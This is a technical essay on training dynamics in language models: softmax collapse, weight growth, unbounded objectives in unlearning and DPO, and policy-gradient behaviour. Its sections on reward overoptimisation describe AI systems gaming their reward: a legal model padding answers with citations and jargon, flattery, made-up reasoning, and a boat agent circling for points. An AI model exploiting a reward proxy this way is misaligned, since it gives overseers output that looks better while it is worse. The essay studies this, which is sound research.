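Computers store numbers with limited precision, so in the common 32-bit format, adding less than about 0.0000001 to 1 gives exactly 1. Softmax divides by a sum of exponentials, and once the correct answer's logit leads by about 16, the other answers no longer affect the computed sum. The correct answer then gets a probability of exactly 1, so the loss and the gradient on that answer's logit are exactly zero. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) call this softmax collapse in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*.

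With two answers, and a gap that grows as in the one-weight model, collapse would begin at roughly these points:

| Number format | Gap between the logits | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 7 | 1,000 |
| 32-bit | 16 | 8 million |
| 64-bit | 36 | 4,500 trillion |

Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using only some of the possible sums. On tasks like this, a network often memorises its training examples first and learns the general rule much later, a delay known as grokking. Without weight decay, the networks stopped improving on unseen sums when softmax collapse set in. This happened earliest with 16-bit arithmetic, later with 32-bit and latest with 64-bit. When only 40% of the sums were used for training, collapse came before the networks had made any progress on the rest.

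After collapse, training still lowers the wrong answers' logits slightly, because their probabilities are tiny but not zero. But when Prieto and colleagues set only the correct answers' gradients to zero, generalisation stopped in much the same way as it does under collapse.

They traced the collapse to the growth in scale. Once a network classified every training example correctly, its updates mostly enlarged its weights, which lowered the loss without changing any answer. When they removed this part of each update, a network reached 100% accuracy on unseen sums within 400 steps. In another experiment, they replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive logits. The networks then learned the rule without weight decay, even though their weights grew substantially. The growth in scale therefore delayed learning, and the rounding errors it caused stopped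 learning altogether.

These were small networks on tasks that are easy to memorise. A language model with an average loss of 2.6 is usually far too uncertain for softmax collapse. In language models, rounding errors can drive growth instead of stopping it. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) attributes runaway growth in output logits to rounding errors that the exponentials amplify. The usual remedies are weight decay and z-loss, a penalty that keeps the sum of the exponentials close to 1. In the language model training run logged in *916 Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill*, the loss started to rise late in training. The developers blamed very large weights in the output layer combined with a low learning rate, and adding z-loss fixed the problem.

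Z-loss alone does not create a finite optimum. If the correct answer's logit stays at 0 while the other logits fall towards minus infinity, the sum of the exponentials approaches 1 and the penalty approaches zero.

### Weights that keep growing

Despite these limits, the weights of language models often grow throughout training. In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) examined 104 saved versions of T5, a language model with 220 million parameters. The norm of the weights grew in proportion to √t, much faster than the log t predicted for separable data. In preliminary experiments, the weights also grew with the usual amounts of weight decay, although a large enough amount prevented this.

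However, T5's norm seems to have grown for a different reason. In the theory for homogeneous networks, the updates eventually point in the same direction as the weights, but in T5 they were almost perpendicular to the weights. By Pythagoras' theorem, a perpendicular step also increases the norm. For example, a step of length 1 takes a norm of 10 to √101, or about 10.05. After many such steps of equal length, the squared norm is proportional to the number of steps t, so the norm grows as √t. Steps in random directions would have the same effect, so this kind of growth is weak evidence that the loss is driving the weights towards infinity.

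Merrill and colleagues also approximated unlimited growth in transformers by multiplying all the weights by 1,000, then compared each network's internal representations before and after. In the final layer of T5, the similarity was at least 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. In smaller models that they trained themselves, it was 1.00. Even at the limit, the attention heads in those smaller models mostly performed simple operations, either picking out one or a few positions in the text or averaging over all of them.

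In more recent measurements, growth slows or reverses. In OPEN-1B, which used AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1, the matrices that determine where attention goes stopped growing after 120 to 180 billion tokens. The matrices that determine what attention passes on kept growing, but ever more slowly. The output matrix, which computes the logits, grew until about 100 billion tokens and then shrank. The model kept improving as this matrix shrank, with held-out loss falling from 2.70 at 100 billion tokens to 2.58 at 400 billion.

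*MuonGS* (2026) reports a similar pattern with the Muon optimiser in models of 160 million and 400 million parameters. With weight decay, the norm rose and then fell. Without it, the norm grew much larger. Models without any control on the norm also performed noticeably worse. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026), weight decay early in the training of a 1.4-billion-parameter model cut the norms to between 12% and 16% of what they would otherwise have been. At the final checkpoint, long after the weight decay ended, the norms were still only 60% to 66% of what they would have been without it. The smaller weights also changed direction more at each step, because a step of a given size turns a short vector further than a long one. Growth in the norm therefore tends to slow later changes in direction.

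*Training nGPT* (2026) gives the clearest sign of logarithmic growth. nGPT is a transformer that fixes the length of its output vectors, so their growth cannot make the logits larger. Instead, the model learns a separate multiplier for each token's logit. In a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens, the average multiplier grew logarithmically after an initial period. This resembles the growth that theory predicts for separable data, and it may come partly from training that keeps lowering the probability of words that never follow a context. But a model should also become more confident as it gets better at predicting text, so the growth need not come from an unattained minimum.

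### Infinite weights for a finite target

*SAD Neural Networks* (Kranz, Gallon and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with smooth activation functions that learn polynomials such as x². It proves that, with a large enough network and dataset, the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero, but only as the parameters go to infinity. Gradient flow that starts with a low enough loss must therefore diverge. This applies even to squared error, which has a reachable minimum in simpler models.

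A network with two hidden units shows why. The softplus function, log(1 + e^z), is slightly curved at zero. The network can multiply x by a small number h in one unit and by −h in the other, apply softplus in both, and add the results. After it subtracts a constant, the sum is close to h²x²/4. Multiplying by 4/h² then gives approximately x². At x = 1, the results are:

| h | Output weights, 4/h² | Error |
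|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 0.0004 |
| 0.01 | 40,000 | 0.000004 |
| 0.001 | 4,000,000 | 0.00000004 |

As the output weights go to infinity, the network only becomes a more accurate approximation of x², so its output at x = 1 goes to 1.

Kranz and colleagues also observed growing norms in experiments with stochastic gradient descent and Adam, including a network that classified handwritten digits. But their theorem covers only gradient flow, and the divergence result does not hold for ReLU networks, which can have reachable minima in this setting. They add that a squared penalty on the weights always creates a minimum and that weight decay in AdamW prevents the divergence.

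### Confidence in language models

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that the probabilities of base models, which are fresh from pretraining, generally matched how often their answers were right, even in models with fewer than a billion parameters. The main exceptions were mathematics problems that the models reasoned through before answering, where they were underconfident. If language models were close to the limit on separable data, they should be badly overconfident, like the classifiers that Wu and colleagues trained for too long.

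Overconfidence appears after base models are trained further to become assistants. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy on factual questions. That gap rose from 0.017 to 0.264 in Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.018 to 0.262 in LLaMA-3.1-8B. On 22,267 questions, the base models each made only 38 to 104 highly confident errors.

The choice of objective seems to matter. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one fine-tuned on example answers with cross-entropy, and one trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Cross-entropy is a proper loss, meaning its expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probabilities, but the DPO objective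 is not. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it suggests that their overconfidence came more from the change of objective than from cross-entropy's unattained minimum.

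## Objectives that really have no floor

Under cross-entropy, a weak penalty is enough to stop the weights from growing because the loss gradient is already shrinking. Some other objectives keep a strong gradient however long training runs, so training can diverge. The results show what a policy looks like when its objective has no limit.

### Unlearning by gradient ascent

Gradient ascent, the unlearning method that runs training backwards, minimises log p, where p is the probability of the text that the model should forget. Take the model with one weight again, with w now standing for the score of that text, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Gradient flow gives

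dw/dt = −1/(1 + e^w)

This is the same equation as before except for the minus sign. Now w falls, so e^w approaches 0 and the speed approaches 1 instead of 0. Starting from w = 0, the solution is w + e^w = 1 − t, and the score soon drops by almost exactly one unit per unit of time.

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimisation (NPO) to slow this fall. Its loss is

loss = (2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

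where p₀ is the probability before unlearning and β is a positive constant. The loss approaches zero as p does, so it has a floor. Its gradient equals the gradient of log p multiplied by

W = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

This factor starts at 1 and fades as p falls. With β = 1, it is only 0.02 once p is a hundredth of p₀. In the one-weight model, the score falls as follows:

| Time t | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 1 |
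|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −9 | −7.5 | −3.2 |
| 100 | −99 | −29.5 | −5.9 |
| 1,000 | −999 | −53.4 | −8.3 |

By the last line, gradient ascent has cut the probability to about 10^(−434), and NPO with β = 1 to about one in 4,000. NPO still has no reachable minimum, but its scores fall only logarithmically. Zhang and colleagues prove the same contrast for logistic models with many weights, if the examples to be forgotten are nearly perpendicular to one another.

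They also compared the methods on Llama-2-7B-chat after training it on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They then tried to make the model forget 1%, 5% or 10% of these authors. Under gradient ascent, its performance on other tasks quickly fell to zero, and it wrote gibberish. The damage spread because the same weights produce all of the model's text.

Gradient ascent also got worse at forgetting as training continued. Zhang and colleagues measured forgetting by comparing the model with one that had never been trained on those authors. On the 1% task, gradient ascent came closest to this standard at the sixth step and then moved rapidly away. A model that was never trained on an author still writes fluent sentences about them, but gets the facts wrong. NPO, combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors, produced answers like this, and with tuning it could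 forget half of the authors or more. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) also attributes NPO's stability to the floor in its loss.

Training on the unbounded objective broke the language model, whereas a policy with the goal of avoiding certain biographies would have avoided them and otherwise written normally.

### Preferences that nobody contradicts

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), let h be the amount by which training has widened the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, compared with a reference model, usually the model before this training. The loss for one pair is

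loss = log(1 + e^(−βh))

This is the cross-entropy loss of the one-weight model, with βh in place of w. It has a floor at zero. But Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that, under the usual model of preferences, minimising it has the same solution as maximising an objective with no ceiling:

average of log(q/(1 − q)) − β × KL divergence

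Here q is the probability that people prefer the model's answer to an alternative, and the KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. A larger β should therefore keep the model closer to the reference.

If people prefer one answer 80% of the time, the best h is log(0.8/0.2)/β, or 1.39/β. If they always prefer it, the logarithm is infinite, so the best h is infinite for every β and the pull towards the reference model has no effect. Preferences often look unanimous in small datasets. When 80% of people prefer an answer and only three of them compare it with the alternative, all three agree about half the time. With a single comparison per pair, every preference in the data is unanimous.

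Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues replace log(q/(1 − q)) with q itself, which cannot exceed 1. For a pair of answers, this leads to a squared loss:

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

The loss is zero when h reaches 1/(2β). With two answers that start out equally likely and a preference that nobody contradicts, the two methods end here:

| β | Gap h with squared loss | Probability of preferred answer | Same probability under DPO |
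|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.51 | approaches 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | approaches 1 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.993 | approaches 1 |

In a small experiment with three possible answers, DPO likewise moved all the probability to the answer that won every comparison, whatever the value of β. It also pushed the probability of an answer that never won towards zero, even when that answer appeared in only one comparison. The squared loss kept the model near the reference when β was large.

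*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that in Pythia-410M, a small language model, the preferred and rejected answers can both become less likely while the gap between their log-probabilities widens. Suppose both start with a probability of 0.1, and training lowers the preferred answer to 0.01 and the rejected one to 0.0001. The gap grows from 0 to 4.6, which lowers the loss, but 99% of the probability now belongs to answers that nobody compared. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) changes the loss so that a penalty outgrows the gain as any probability nears zero, and proves that a best policy then exists.

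### Optimising a learned reward

Developers can also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they train a separate reward model on human comparisons and then train the policy to raise the scores that model gives. The score is an unnormalised number, like a logit, so it has no built-in ceiling. It is also only a proxy for what people want.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then optimised GPT-3 models against those. The true reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Their fitted curve for reinforcement learning is

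true reward = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b depend on the reward model. The peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). At 2.7 times that distance, the policy is no better than when it started. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, chosen for illustration, the curve gives:

| Distance d | True reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 1.3 |
| 12.2 | 0.0 |
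| 20 | −4.0 |

Random errors in the proxy would normally only slow the improvement. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length where it no longer helps. The team had seen optimised policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better. A penalty on KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model.

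This decline can occur without gradient descent. Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall when they left the policy unchanged, had it write many answers, and kept the one with the highest proxy score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which the true reward has at most one turning point as this selection gets stricter.

An unbounded objective isn't necessary for true reward to decline, either. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied small simulated worlds in which every reward has a best policy that training can reach. They still found that true reward declined in 19.3% of 30,400 trials.

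Their explanation is geometric. Suppose the rubbish-collecting robot's owner wants a clean floor, but the robot earns a point for each wrapper it drops in its bin. At first it learns to spend idle time collecting, which earns points and cleans the floor. Once it spends all its time collecting, it can earn more only by using that time differently, for instance tipping out the bin and picking up the same wrappers again. Mathematically, the possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces. Training moves through the solid in the direction that raises the proxy fastest until it hits a face and has to turn. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

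Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. The developer assumes a limit on how much the proxy and true rewards disagree, and stops training once the proxy reward gained per unit of change in behaviour drops below a threshold set by that limit. The rule prevented every decline in their trials, but stopping early lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

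More recent work connects the stopping point to the amount of human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Moving further from the starting policy therefore stops helping when K is around log M. Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons raises that limit by only log 100, or about 4.6. The formula fitted well in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, although those experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy.

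### Rare answers with enormous scores

The lack of a ceiling matters most when a few answers can receive enormous scores by mistake. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether a KL penalty still protects against such errors. That depends on how quickly high scores become rare, which is at least exponentially fast in a light-tailed distribution and slower than that in a heavy-tailed one.

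Suppose that a policy raises its average score by 10 by giving an answer worth 1,000 points one time in a hundred, and otherwise behaves as before. The table shows the KL divergence this takes if the starting policy exceeds a score of x with probability 1/x² (a heavy tail) or e^(−x) (a light tail), and what happens when the answers are rarer and their scores larger:

| Score of the rare answer | How often the policy gives it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
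|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

If the distribution of scores has a heavy tail, the policy can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence, while nearly all its answers stay as good or bad as before. Raising the average by a given amount takes some minimum KL divergence if the tail is light. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty lets true quality rise without limit.

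They then tested two open reward models for heavy tails and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for the highest-scoring input they could find, using a method designed to find text that causes model errors. Producing that text 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by only about 0.02. This is reassuring about those two models, but the independence assumption probably fails in practice, and future reward models may have heavier tails.

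### Putting a ceiling on the reward

Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophe if the bound applies to each answer. Bounding only the average score can make matters worse. Once the average is near its ceiling, a policy gains almost nothing by raising it further and gains more by reducing its KL divergence. Reducing the divergence favours rare answers with enormous scores.

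Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, bound each answer's reward with a sigmoid, the S-shaped function that turned w into a probability in the one-weight model:

reward = 1/(1 + e^(−(r − r₀)))

Here r is the reward model's score for the policy's answer and r₀ is its score for a reference answer. When r exceeds r₀ by 2 points, the reward is 0.88. At 5 points it is 0.993, and at 10 points it is 0.99995. Going from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.007 to the reward, while the raw score would have increased by 5.

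They trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with PPO, a common policy gradient method. Another language model then compared its answers with those of the same model before reinforcement learning, correcting for length:

| Treatment of the score | Win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clipped to a band around its running average | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
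| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Before reinforcement learning, the average length was 899. Clipping may have failed because the band rises with the scores. Standardising the scores, which resembles the rescaling of advantages in many reinforcement learning methods, also failed, with a win rate of 0.03%.

The larger Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B also collapsed under the raw score and stayed stable with the sigmoid. Qwen3-4B improved gradually either way. The sigmoid did not much improve the best version of the model reached during training. Its main benefit was that good performance lasted longer, which gave developers more time to stop training.

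A sigmoid reward approaches a maximum without reaching it, much as cross-entropy approaches a minimum. Unlike a homeostatic reward, it never penalises a score for being too high. It ranks answers to a given question in the same order as the raw score, so it keeps all of the reward model's errors. But the policy gains very little by pushing those errors to extremes, and even a weak KL penalty can outweigh that gain.

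The penalty has to measure distance from a fixed starting point. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found that PPO kept each update small even in runs that eventually over-optimised, so many small updates can still move a policy far from where it started. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for varied answers did not reliably control that distance, and the results differed between model sizes.

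*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model that exploited its reward while being trained by reinforcement learning to answer legal questions. Its proxy reward rose during training, but its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers also became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and more legal jargon. Accuracy on a smaller test had already fallen from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of 476, when the logged KL divergence was still below 0.01. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), lists wordiness, flattering agreement and made-up reasoning as common reward-hacking strategies, which can occur together.

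### Exploitation and pursuit

The legal model's use of citations and jargon grew over the course of training, as each update made such language a little more likely, and it kept growing well after the additions had stopped being useful. This resembles the behavior of a system that cannot get enough of something, but the model's parameters stay fixed once training ends. If someone then asks it the same question a thousand times in separate conversations, the last answers will contain about as many citations as the first. Unlimited pursuit would mean, for example, that the fixed model went on adding citations to an answer that already had hundreds.

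The resemblance is closer when a policy collects reward repeatedly during a single task. Kwa and colleagues cite a 2016 agent that learned to play a boat-racing game. It scored highly without finishing the course by circling and hitting the same targets each time they reappeared. With its parameters fixed, such an agent continues for as long as the game lasts, however many points it already has, and the robot that tips out its bin would likewise keep collecting reward.

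The boat circled because the game gave points for every target, with no limit on repeats, and circling earned more points than racing. Training on a loss with a reachable minimum could also have produced circling. If the game had counted each target only once, circling would have earned nothing after the first lap, even if training could lower the loss without limit.

A policy can also exploit a reward model without planning to obtain reward. For example, it can write long answers because training made them likely, without representing the reward model at all. Gao and colleagues distinguish this from active manipulation of the proxy, which they thought their GPT-3 models were too weak to do. They warned that their curves might break down for models capable of it.

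## How reward changes a policy, and when the push ends

In the reinforcement learning version of the argument, training always pushes a policy to get more reward. Whether this is right depends on how a reward changes the logits.

### From rewards to logits

Suppose the rubbish-collecting robot is in one particular situation and gives each action a probability π(a) by applying softmax to its logits. If action a earns a reward r(a), the average reward is

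J = sum of π(a) × r(a) over all actions

Raising the logit of action a slightly makes a more likely, at a rate of π(a)(1 − π(a)), and makes every other action b less likely, at a rate of π(a)π(b). Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives

slope of J with respect to the logit of a = π(a) × (r(a) − J)

Policy gradient methods move each logit in proportion to this slope. The part in brackets is the advantage of the action. For example, suppose that only entering the next room earns a point, so the average reward is 0.21:

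| Action | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the next room | 0.21 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.166 |
| Return to the charger | 0.69 | 0 | −0.21 | −0.145 |
| Stand still | 0.10 | 0 | −0.21 | −0.021 |

Adding 1,000 points to all three rewards would also add 1,000 to the average, so the last two columns would stay the same. If all three actions earned the same reward, whether zero or a million points, every push would be zero. The push depends on how much the actions' rewards differ, not on how much reward the robot gets.

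In practice, the training program cannot average over every possible action. It lets the policy act, then raises or lowers the log-probability of each action taken, in proportion to that action's advantage. This gives the same push on average, but only the actions the policy has tried contribute to any one update.

### One success and one failure

Now suppose there are just two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0, and let q be the probability of choosing the one that earns nothing. The formula raises one logit at a rate of q(1 − q) and lowers the other at the same rate. The gap between them therefore grows at 2q(1 − q), and q changes at

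dq/dt = −2q²(1 − q)²

When q is small, this is close to −2q², which gives q ≈ 1/(2t). Starting from even odds, the exact solution is:

| Time t | Gap between the logits | Probability of failure | 1/(2t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.064 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 0.000504 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 | 0.0000005 | 0.0000005 |

The gap grows logarithmically, as it does under cross-entropy on separable data. If p is the probability of success, the slope of p equals p times the slope of log p, so once p is close to 1, maximising the average reward changes the logits almost as fast as minimising cross-entropy does. The average reward cannot exceed 1, and no finite logits make it equal 1, so premise 1 also holds for this bounded reward.

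Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that the same rate applies to any number of actions when training uses exact gradients. The shortfall from the best possible reward is at most a constant divided by t. If the learning rate is no larger than 1, the shortfall is also eventually at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the difference between the best and second-best rewards. They extended both results to tasks with many situations, provided each situation has its own logits and any situation can be the starting point in training.

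The constant depends heavily on the starting policy. Mei and colleagues gave three actions rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the starting probabilities were 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to the best one after 100 updates. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy moved towards the action worth 0.9 and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

Developers can create a finite optimum by adding an entropy bonus. If the bonus is τ times the entropy, the best policy is softmax(r/τ). With rewards of 1 and 0 and τ = 0.2, the gap between the logits settles at 5 and the probability of success at 0.993. Mei and colleagues proved that training approaches the optimum exponentially fast with the bonus, compared with a rate of 1/t without it.

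### Attempts that earn similar rewards

The push is also weak when a policy almost never succeeds, because each push is multiplied by π(a). If the robot chooses the right action one time in a million, the push on that action's logit is about one millionth. Under cross-entropy, with the right action as the label, the push would be almost 1.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version of this. For any one input, the size of the policy gradient is at most

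constant × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

The upper limit on the gradient for an input depends on the standard deviation of the reward across the model's possible answers to that input. It also depends on a constant, which varies with the length of the answers and how strongly the parameters affect the logits. If the standard deviation becomes a thousand times smaller, the limit becomes a hundred times smaller. This is true whether the average reward is high or low, so a vanishing gradient doesn't mean that the policy has obtained all the reward available.

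They looked for this effect in seven text-generation tasks, using the small language models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the tasks, the pretrained model's answers to many inputs all earned about the same low reward. Reinforcement learning changed the rewards on such inputs less than on others. The correlation between the initial standard deviation of an input's reward and the later change in its reward was 0.48 for answering questions about a text and 0.46 for describing tables. When they trained the same models on example answers instead, the correlations were 0.05 and 0.16.

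To rule out the possibility that the models had failed to sample any good answers, Razin and colleagues built classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the gradient exactly. Reinforcement learning still could not reach a high reward in a reasonable time on inputs whose rewards initially varied little, while supervised training quickly did. In a simplified linear model, they proved that reinforcement learning needs time at least proportional to 1/s², where s is the initial standard deviation of the reward, while supervised training needs time at most proportional to log(1/s). If s is 0.01, these are 10,000 and about 4.6, ignoring constants.

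All these experiments used Adam, which enlarges small gradients. But Adam rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so inputs whose rewards vary little still contribute little to the update compared with the others. (If rewards varied little for every input in a batch, Adam would enlarge the whole update, as it does late in training on separable data.) Higher learning rates and entropy bonuses did not help either. Brief supervised training did help. When it used 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual steps, reinforcement learning later reached 96% of the reward it reached after full supervised training. These models were small by current standards, and none of the rewards came from human feedback.

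### Which behaviours gain probability

A policy can also get stuck on behaviour that is only fairly good. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied policies with rewards of 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for all others. Suppose the best answer starts with a probability of 0.001 and the mediocre one with 0.1. The average reward is then −0.818, and the pushes are:

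best answer: 0.001 × 1.818 = 0.0018

mediocre answer: 0.1 × 1.618 = 0.16

The mediocre answer's logit rises about 89 times as fast as the best answer's. As the mediocre answer takes over, the best answer becomes even less likely, and its advantage falls toward 0.2 because the average reward approaches 0.8. Shang and colleagues proved that the delay in learning the best answer can be arbitrarily long if that answer is rare enough at the start. Giving the mediocre answer a low reward can therefore speed up training.

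They found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, where one might be to start its response with a verb. If the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, giving half a point for each could make it learn only the easier one. Giving a point only for following both could make it learn both. This did not happen with every pair, and half points sometimes worked better.

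A robot that usually picks up one wrapper and rarely two could likewise keep picking up one for a long time, even if two earned more reward. The push towards picking up two would be weak but still positive, so this would not be satiation.

Shang and colleagues also proved that changing the rewards of very improbable answers hardly affects the resulting policy, even with exact gradients, to which every answer contributes. But this guarantee weakens quickly as training continues. In one version, rewards change by 1 and the policies may differ by at most 0.01. The guarantee then holds for one unit of training time only if the affected answers start with a total probability below about one in a million. For each further unit of time, they must be 22,000 times rarer. The proof also assumes that rewards lie between −1 and 1, so it doesn't cover the rare answers with enormous scores that Kwa and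 colleagues worried about.

We would therefore expect reinforcement learning to work mainly with behaviours that the starting model already produces. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares trained models with their base models, including how varied their answers are at a given temperature. Temperature is a number that divides all the logits before softmax, and raising it makes the answers more varied. On a set of competition mathematics problems, at a temperature of 0.6, the base model Qwen2.5-7B had an entropy of about 0.47, while the version trained by reinforcement learning had an entropy of only 0.22. Raising the trained model's temperature to 0.9 brought its entropy back to 0.47. This is some evidence that training sharpened the model's existing choices, although two models with the same entropy can still give different answers.

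Behaviours that the policy has never tried can also become more likely. The simple formula assumes that each action's logit changes independently, but a neural network computes all its logits from shared parameters. The full formula that Shang and colleagues use therefore adds a push from every other answer, which is larger when the model represents the two answers more similarly. If the robot's network represents picking up ten wrappers and picking up eleven similarly, a reward for ten will also make eleven more likely.

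### Running out of entropy

As a policy concentrates on fewer answers, its attempts become more alike, so their rewards differ less and the push weakens. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured how a language model's performance, R, rises as its entropy, H, falls. They found that

R = −a × e^H + b

where a and b are fitted constants. The quantity e^H can be read as an effective number of equally likely choices. On this formula, going from 1.6 choices to 1.3 improves performance as much as going from 1.3 to 1. With only one choice left, H is zero and performance has reached its ceiling, b − a.

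Cui and colleagues tested eleven models from four families with three reinforcement learning algorithms, without a KL penalty. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, the models lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual gains.

Reinforcing a likely action makes the policy more predictable, while reinforcing a rare one makes it less so. In these runs, the entropy fell because the likely actions mostly had the higher advantages. Cui and colleagues therefore limited the updates on the tokens that contributed most to the fall. One of their methods, KL-Cov, penalises large changes on these tokens. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for a training library, once the entropy had levelled off under ordinary training, it was more than ten times higher under KL-Cov. Average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6 to 40.6 for a model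 with 7 billion parameters, and from 45.8 to 52.2 for one with 32 billion.

A model can therefore learn past this ceiling. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an adjustable entropy bonus kept the policy's entropy near its level before training. Accuracy on a mathematics competition still rose, and overtook that of a model trained without the bonus. Performance in ordinary training may level off because the policy no longer tries enough different answers, even though better ones exist.

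### Putting advantages on a fixed scale

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, a checker scores the answers, and GRPO calculates

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If seven of eight answers are correct and each correct one earns 1 point, the average is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.125/0.331 = +0.38, and the wrong one gets −0.875/0.331 = −2.65. If a correct answer earned only 0.01 points, the average and the standard deviation would both be a hundred times smaller, so the advantages would still be +0.38 and −2.65.

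Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate how strong the resulting update is. With right-or-wrong rewards, it equals the group's standard deviation multiplied by the difference between the average gradients of the correct and the incorrect answers. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so the multiplier becomes the square of the standard deviation:

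| Correct answers out of 8 | Multiplier with division | Multiplier without division |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise calculates that leaving out the division can shrink the advantages nearly threefold in groups of eight, and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128.

Even with the division, the push fades as the model's success rate approaches 100%. A group of eight answers doesn't change the policy when all eight earn the same reward. If each answer is correct with probability p, this happens with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is 92% when p is 0.99 and 99.2% when p is 0.999. In a model with a single logit and a small failure probability q, the average push is about 2.65q with the division and 0.875q without it. The division makes the push about three times as strong, but both versions shrink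 in proportion to q.

Bay and Yearick applied their formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B solves each one. With groups of eight answers, 44% of the problems would produce no update, because the answers would be all correct or all incorrect. In a simulation of training on 6,000 problems, the share of such groups rose towards 100% as the policy mastered the problems.

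Developers can keep the push going by changing the method. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every answer gets the same reward and samples more, which took 3.5 times as many samples in the simulation. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyses adding artificial failures to a group in which every answer is correct. Adding one failure to eight correct answers gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.33, and adding eight gives each an advantage of 0.97. According to the paper, however, a larger advantage does not lead to better performance.

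### Rewards that keep rising and rewards that go flat

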